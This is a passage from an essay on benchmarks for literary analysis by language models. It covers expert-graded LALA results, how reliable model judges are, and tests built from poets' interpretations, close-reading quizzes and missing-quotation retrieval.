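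Cameron proposes running the whole pipeline, as a control, on works published before the source could have influenced them. Any allusion it reported there would be false. This is difficult to do with the King James Bible. An English work from before 1611 could not have used that translation, but its author may have known the earlier English Bibles from which the translators took much of their wording, so a match could still be biblical. A modern translation of Homer would not be a reliable control either, because its translator may have had the King James Bible in mind.

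It might be easier to keep McCarthy's novels and change the source. A researcher could replace the Bible with a long religious text in a similar style that McCarthy could not have read, such as one first published after his death in 2023. The replacement would need to avoid borrowing from the Bible, or it and the novels would share a source, as Matthew and Peter do. If the pipeline reported 20 allusions to the replacement, the 234 new findings would look fairly secure, but if it reported 200, most of the 234 could be coincidence.

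Cameron also suggests a check in the other direction, using authors whose notebooks record what they were reading and copying. This would help measure recall, since a notebook may contain borrowings that no critic has noticed. Notebooks would also be better evidence of intention than a critic's judgement, because a verse copied beside a draft shows that the writer had it in mind.

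## Literary answers graded by experts

Cameron's comparison with published scholarship shows whether a model finds an allusion, but not how well it explains what the allusion does in the novel. Someone who knows the literature has to read the explanation to score it. In *The LALA Benchmark*, published in October 2026, scholars read and scored answers from 17 models.

The models received LALA's 236 questions without the ideal answers. Six of the scholars who had written those answers then graded the responses. They gave 0 for little or no successful analysis, 1 for substantial analysis that was incomplete or partly wrong, and 2 for an analysis that covered the required points. They accepted wording that differed from the ideal answer. When a literary question had several reasonable readings, they judged whether the response covered the points the question's author thought necessary.

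Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.3% of the available marks, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.9%. The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, got 51.1%.

In a second run, the models answered up to ten reworded versions of nearly every question. Two model judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and the much smaller Qwen3 14B, graded these answers using the same scale and ideal answers.

### What the literary questions test

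The 17 models averaged 35.1% on the 40 questions classed as literary analysis and 39.7% on the whole test. Two of the 17 are base models, trained to continue a text but not yet to answer questions, and they scored under 3% overall. If they also scored almost nothing on the literary questions, the other 15 averaged just under 40% on those questions.

The researchers do not report literary scores for each model. The closest figures are for Textuality, a broader category, and count each skill a question was meant to test. The three leading models got full credit for 52.5% of these skills, and the open models, excluding base models, for 27.4%. The leading models therefore probably score well above 35.1% on literary analysis, but Textuality is a poor substitute for it because 49 of its 100 questions concern philology, and 23 of those also concern phonology, the sound systems of languages.

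LALA also has no separate category for allusion, metaphor or irony. Four questions give some idea of how it tests figurative and allusive language. The table shows the average score across all 17 models, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Human graders | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why two people laugh at a pun on "number" | 52.9 | 35.9 | 42.1 |
| A request based on a misread metaphor in a folk song | 41.2 | 22.9 | 37.6 |
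| How Othello's "Excellent wretch!" shows his jealousy | 29.4 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten as a chatbot's reply | 0.0 | 0.6 | 28.5 |

The Othello question has a false premise. When Othello calls Desdemona an "excellent wretch", he does not yet suspect her, and the ideal answer cites Samuel Johnson's explanation that "wretch" was then a term of tenderness. A good answer requires knowledge of the play and the old sense of the word, and it has to contradict the person asking. A low score doesn't show which of these requirements the model failed to meet.

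In the folk-song question, the user misreads a metaphor and asks for lewd anime recommendations based on that misreading. Three models refused without discussing the metaphor, so their answers don't show whether they understood it. One of the larger Qwen3 models also refused but explained the metaphor.

Human graders can also reward an answer for leaving a question open. In one LALA dialogue, a speaker promises a lot of backstory and the other replies "Drop the lore man", which could mean "tell me" or "leave it out". Full marks require both readings. DeepSeek-R1 chose "leave it out", while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "tell me" and mentioned the other reading only to dismiss it. The average score was 11.8%. In a multiple-choice test with one right option, either model could have scored a point for its choice, even though the dialogue doesn't settle which reading is correct.

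### Hamlet as a chatbot

All 17 answers to the Hamlet question got zero from the human graders. The models had to recognise the original speech and explain how the chatbot style changed its meaning and turned it into a parody. On the reworded versions, Sol gave zero to 168 of 170 answers and partial credit to the other two.

The scores don't show whether any model recognised the parody. A model might identify the speech as Hamlet's and notice the chatbot style, yet say little about the effect of combining them. LALA also has marks for individual skills, which could have recorded such partial success, but the graders filled these in separately only for answers with an overall score of 1. Answers with an overall score of zero automatically got zero for every skill.

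One answer does look like a failure to recognise the passage. GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as a possible expression of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice. Hamlet's most famous soliloquy does contemplate suicide, so this reading had some basis, but the model responded as if a user were speaking sincerely. However, safety training may have made the model offer help whether or not it recognised Shakespeare.

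Qwen, the other model judge, graded the same 170 answers as Sol, using the same ideal answer, and gave them 28.5% of the marks. This is equivalent to partial credit for 97 answers. Qwen's scores suggest that many answers contained something relevant, but it is the less reliable judge, so they are weak evidence that the zeros were too harsh.

Sol's marks for literary analysis as a whole show a similar pattern, at 83.7% for relevance, 36.9% for accuracy and 27.6% for covering the ideal answer. So most responses were on the right subject but left out much of what the question's author wanted. Some of these omissions will be serious, but others may be points a good reader could reasonably leave out. The researchers say that about 50 of the ideal answers are only examples of one possible correct answer.

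The Hamlet question probably tests both whether a model recognises parody and whether it agrees with one scholar's account of the parody. Giving the question to people as well would help to separate the two. If literature graduates who had not seen the ideal answer also scored near zero, the question would mostly be measuring agreement. LALA has no human comparison for any of its questions.

Hershcovich and colleagues propose testing the two separately by giving a model separate tasks on the same passage. The model first names the earlier text that the passage might invoke, and graders check that the source is traceable and the connection justified. It then explains what the reference does in the passage. A model that named the play but missed the joke in the Hamlet speech would pass the first task and fail the second.

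### Can a model do the grading?

Sol ranked the 17 models almost exactly as the human graders did. The rank correlation was 0.988, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the two agreed on which model was better in 132 of 136 pairs. In one of the remaining pairs, Sol placed itself above Gemini, while the human graders placed Gemini higher. Sol may have favoured its own answers, since the records it graded included each model's name. The human graders could also see the names.

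The high correlation is good evidence that the ranking is stable, but much weaker evidence that Sol can grade a literary answer. The models' overall scores range from under 3% to 72%, so many pairs of models are easy to put in order. Each score is also an average over 222 questions, which lets mistakes on single answers cancel out. On single questions, Sol's average mark for a model differed from the human mark by at least one point, on a scale of 0 to 2, in 20.7% of cases.

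Some of those differences are very large. On one question classed as literary analysis, the human graders gave the models 88.2% of the marks, which is what the models would get if all 15 non-base models had perfect scores. Sol gave 2.1% and Qwen 4.7%. The human graders may have been generous, or the rewording may have changed what the question required. Nobody can tell which, because the humans and Sol graded different answers.

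The rewording changed some questions. One version turned a request for a "Miltonic sonnet", a specific poetic form, into a request for a sonnet inspired by Milton. Having people and Sol grade the same answers would remove this uncertainty.

Qwen's grading shows how a weaker judge can misgrade an answer even when given the ideal one. In the "number" question, Rob is wearing a bright blue funky shirt and gives Jane a gardener's telephone number from memory. She asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. They laugh because "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing, and Rob is pretending she meant the shirt.

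GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, explained instead that Rob had bought a vinyl record and given Jane the track number of a song about a gardener. There is no record or song in the story. Qwen gave this answer full marks for explaining a double meaning, and Sol gave it zero. The answer did describe a pun on "number", but the model had made it up. Qwen also ranked GPT-OSS second of the 17 models, while the human graders and Sol both ranked it eleventh.

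One judge gave zero and the other full marks on only 0.6% of the answers. More often, Qwen gave partial credit where Sol gave none.

Other researchers have had better results with cheap judges. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive model configurations grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and giving the judges the official answer did the most to make them consistent. Nobakhtian and colleagues likewise found that an answer key made GPT-4o a much better grader of Persian allusions.

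Qwen had an official answer too, so a key is evidently not always enough. One possible explanation is that a named allusion or an exam answer is easier to check against a key than an account of why something is funny. Another is that Lin's figure measures how closely the judges agree with one another, and they could all make the same mistake. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares how five models and three people rated the same answers to cultural questions. On how well an answer did its task, the models agreed with the people 88% as closely as the people agreed with each other. On two more subjective scales, the figures were 58% and 66%.

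### Poets grading readings of their own poems

Wang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Poller*, collected 40 unpublished modern Chinese poems from five established poets. GPT-4 Turbo interpreted each poem under eight headings, including imagery, rhetorical techniques, and thought and emotion. Each poet then scored the interpretations of their own poems from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (completely correct).

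The poets gave GPT-4 Turbo's answers an average of 79.1 overall and 77.8 for rhetorical techniques. For the latter, the model had to say which techniques a poem used, such as metaphor and personification, and what they were for. This comes closer to testing recognition than most of LALA's questions do, and because the poems were unpublished, the model could not have read a critic's explanation of them. The poets also knew what they had meant, like the people in Oprea and Magdy's study who labelled their own sarcastic tweets.

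The score of 77.8 combines naming a technique with explaining it, so it is not the percentage of metaphors the model found. Only one person graded each reading. Without scores for human readers, it is also hard to say whether 77.8 is high, because the poets might have given a good critic 95 or 80.

Four model judges graded the same readings, and all gave higher scores than the poets did. Their averages ranged from 87.7 for Qwen2.5-Turbo to 93.5 for GPT-4 Turbo, which was grading its own work. The researchers then had the judges grade as if they were the poet, using the poet's biography, views on poetry and critical reception. This reduced GPT-4 Turbo's average error by 57%. These judges are much older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave lower scores than LALA's human graders, so newer models may not score higher than people do.

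### Close reading as multiple choice

Expert grading is slow, so some researchers use expert judgement to build the test and let a program mark the answers. In *KRISTEVA*, Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) started with 49 exam essays from an introductory literature course at the University of Texas at Austin. They discarded essays with grades below 80%, had GPT-4o extract and summarise the students' observations, and used these as the right answers in 1,331 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote most of the wrong options.

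The questions cover 11 tasks in close reading, the detailed analysis of how a passage's language creates meaning. Three PhD students in the humanities answered a small subset for comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the tasks and overall.

| Task | Chance | Best of 19 models | Three readers | Readers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the device in a quoted phrase | 25.2 | 49.3 | 43.5, 66.7, 65.2 | 57.1 |
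| Find where a named device occurs | 24.7 | 98.6 | 100, 100, 94.1 | 97.5 |
| Identify the parts of the device | 25.6 | 83.3 | 52.2, 91.7, 69.6 | 67.3 |
| Explain its purpose | 22.2 | 67.5 | 63.6, 71.4, 52.9 | 60.7 |
| Explain its significance and effect | 24.1 | 75.6 | 61.1, 71.4, 50.0 | 58.5 |
| All 11 tasks | 25.5 | 69.7 | 65.4, 74.7, 61.5 | 65.6 |

Sui and colleagues conclude that the models trail experienced readers on 10 of the 11 tasks, but they compare the best model with whichever reader did best on each task. With so few questions per reader, one of the three will often score highly by luck, and on two of the tasks at least one reader got nothing right. The best model scored below the readers' average on only three tasks, and Microsoft's Phi-4 was four points above that average overall. The readers disagreed a good deal, and two of them struggled to adapt to the multiple-choice format.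 A model also wrote the wrong options, which may have made them easier for models to reject.

Naming the device is the closest of these tasks to recognition, and it is one of the three on which the readers' average was higher. But the model is given the phrase and told that it contains a device, so it only has to classify it. Some of the phrases could also have more than one right label. In Euripides' play, Medea asks Creon, the king who is banishing her, "how did you ever hurt me?" This is both a rhetorical question and ironic. The devices include allusion and metaphor, but Sui and colleagues do not report separate scores for them.

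Nearly every model found named literary devices easily. Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest, scored 93.8%, so this task hardly distinguishes models that read well from those that read poorly.

### The missing quotation

Thai and Iyyer (2025), in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, remove a quotation from published criticism and ask the model to supply it without giving answer options. The model receives the whole novel and up to four sentences of the critic's argument on either side of the gap. The test has 292 examples from seven novels, including *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. A program can mark the answers because the correct answer is the quotation the critic used.

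Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right passage in 64.7% of the examples when it also had to explain its choice. GPT-4.1 managed 51.0%, and the best open model, DeepSeek-R1, 29.1%. On 40 of the examples, Gemini scored 62.5% and a human expert 55.0%. (The abstract gives the expert's score as 50%.)

The claim that Gemini beat an expert is based on its 25 correct answers against the expert's 22. The expert was one of the two researchers, who had read all the novels and selected the examples. The scoring may slightly favour the model, because it depends on overlap with the critic's quotation, which is more likely in a longer answer. Gemini's answers averaged three times the length of the right quotation, and the expert's about twice.

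Memorised text could also have helped the models, since both the novels and the criticism were already in print. Thai and Iyyer flagged the examples that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the book, but they did not automatically remove them and give no separate score for the unflagged ones.

In one example, a critic calls Chillingworth, the wronged husband in *The Scarlet Letter*, a figure of melodrama. The missing passage describes horror twisting across his features "like a snake gliding swiftly over them". The expert identified it, citing its exaggerated language, but Gemini, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose a calmer description of his uneven shoulders. Thai and Iyyer take this as a sign that the models struggle with literary nuance. But the critic says in the next sentence that the missing passage describes the moment when Chillingworth recognised Hester, whereas in the passage the models chose,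 Hester is observing him. The models may have missed this plot clue as much as the stylistic one.

The design tests recognition of metaphor and allusion only indirectly. A model can often find the passage from the characters and events that the critic mentions, and many of the quotations may contain neither a metaphor nor an allusion. The design does test whether a model can connect a critic's claim with evidence somewhere in a whole novel, which a quiz on single sentences cannot test.

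A fixed answer key also penalises good alternatives. In an example from *Frankenstein*, a critic discusses Elizabeth's speech in defence of Justine, a servant on trial for murder. Gemini and the expert both chose the sentence describing the crowd's hostile reaction. The program marked them wrong because the critic had quoted Frankenstein on his own gloomy imagination, but the sentence about the crowd fits the critic's argument well.

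An expert grader could have given them credit. Hershcovich and colleagues also recommend using several reference readings for each question and recording every grader's judgement and reasons. They would have scholars challenge the model's reading, to test whether the model can defend a well-supported claim and revise a weak one. This takes a lot of expert time. LALA needed 4,012 marks to give each answer one human grade, and one grade per answer is too few to measure how often its graders would have disagreed. Three grades per answer would have required more than 12,000 marks, for a test with only 41 questions on literary analysis.
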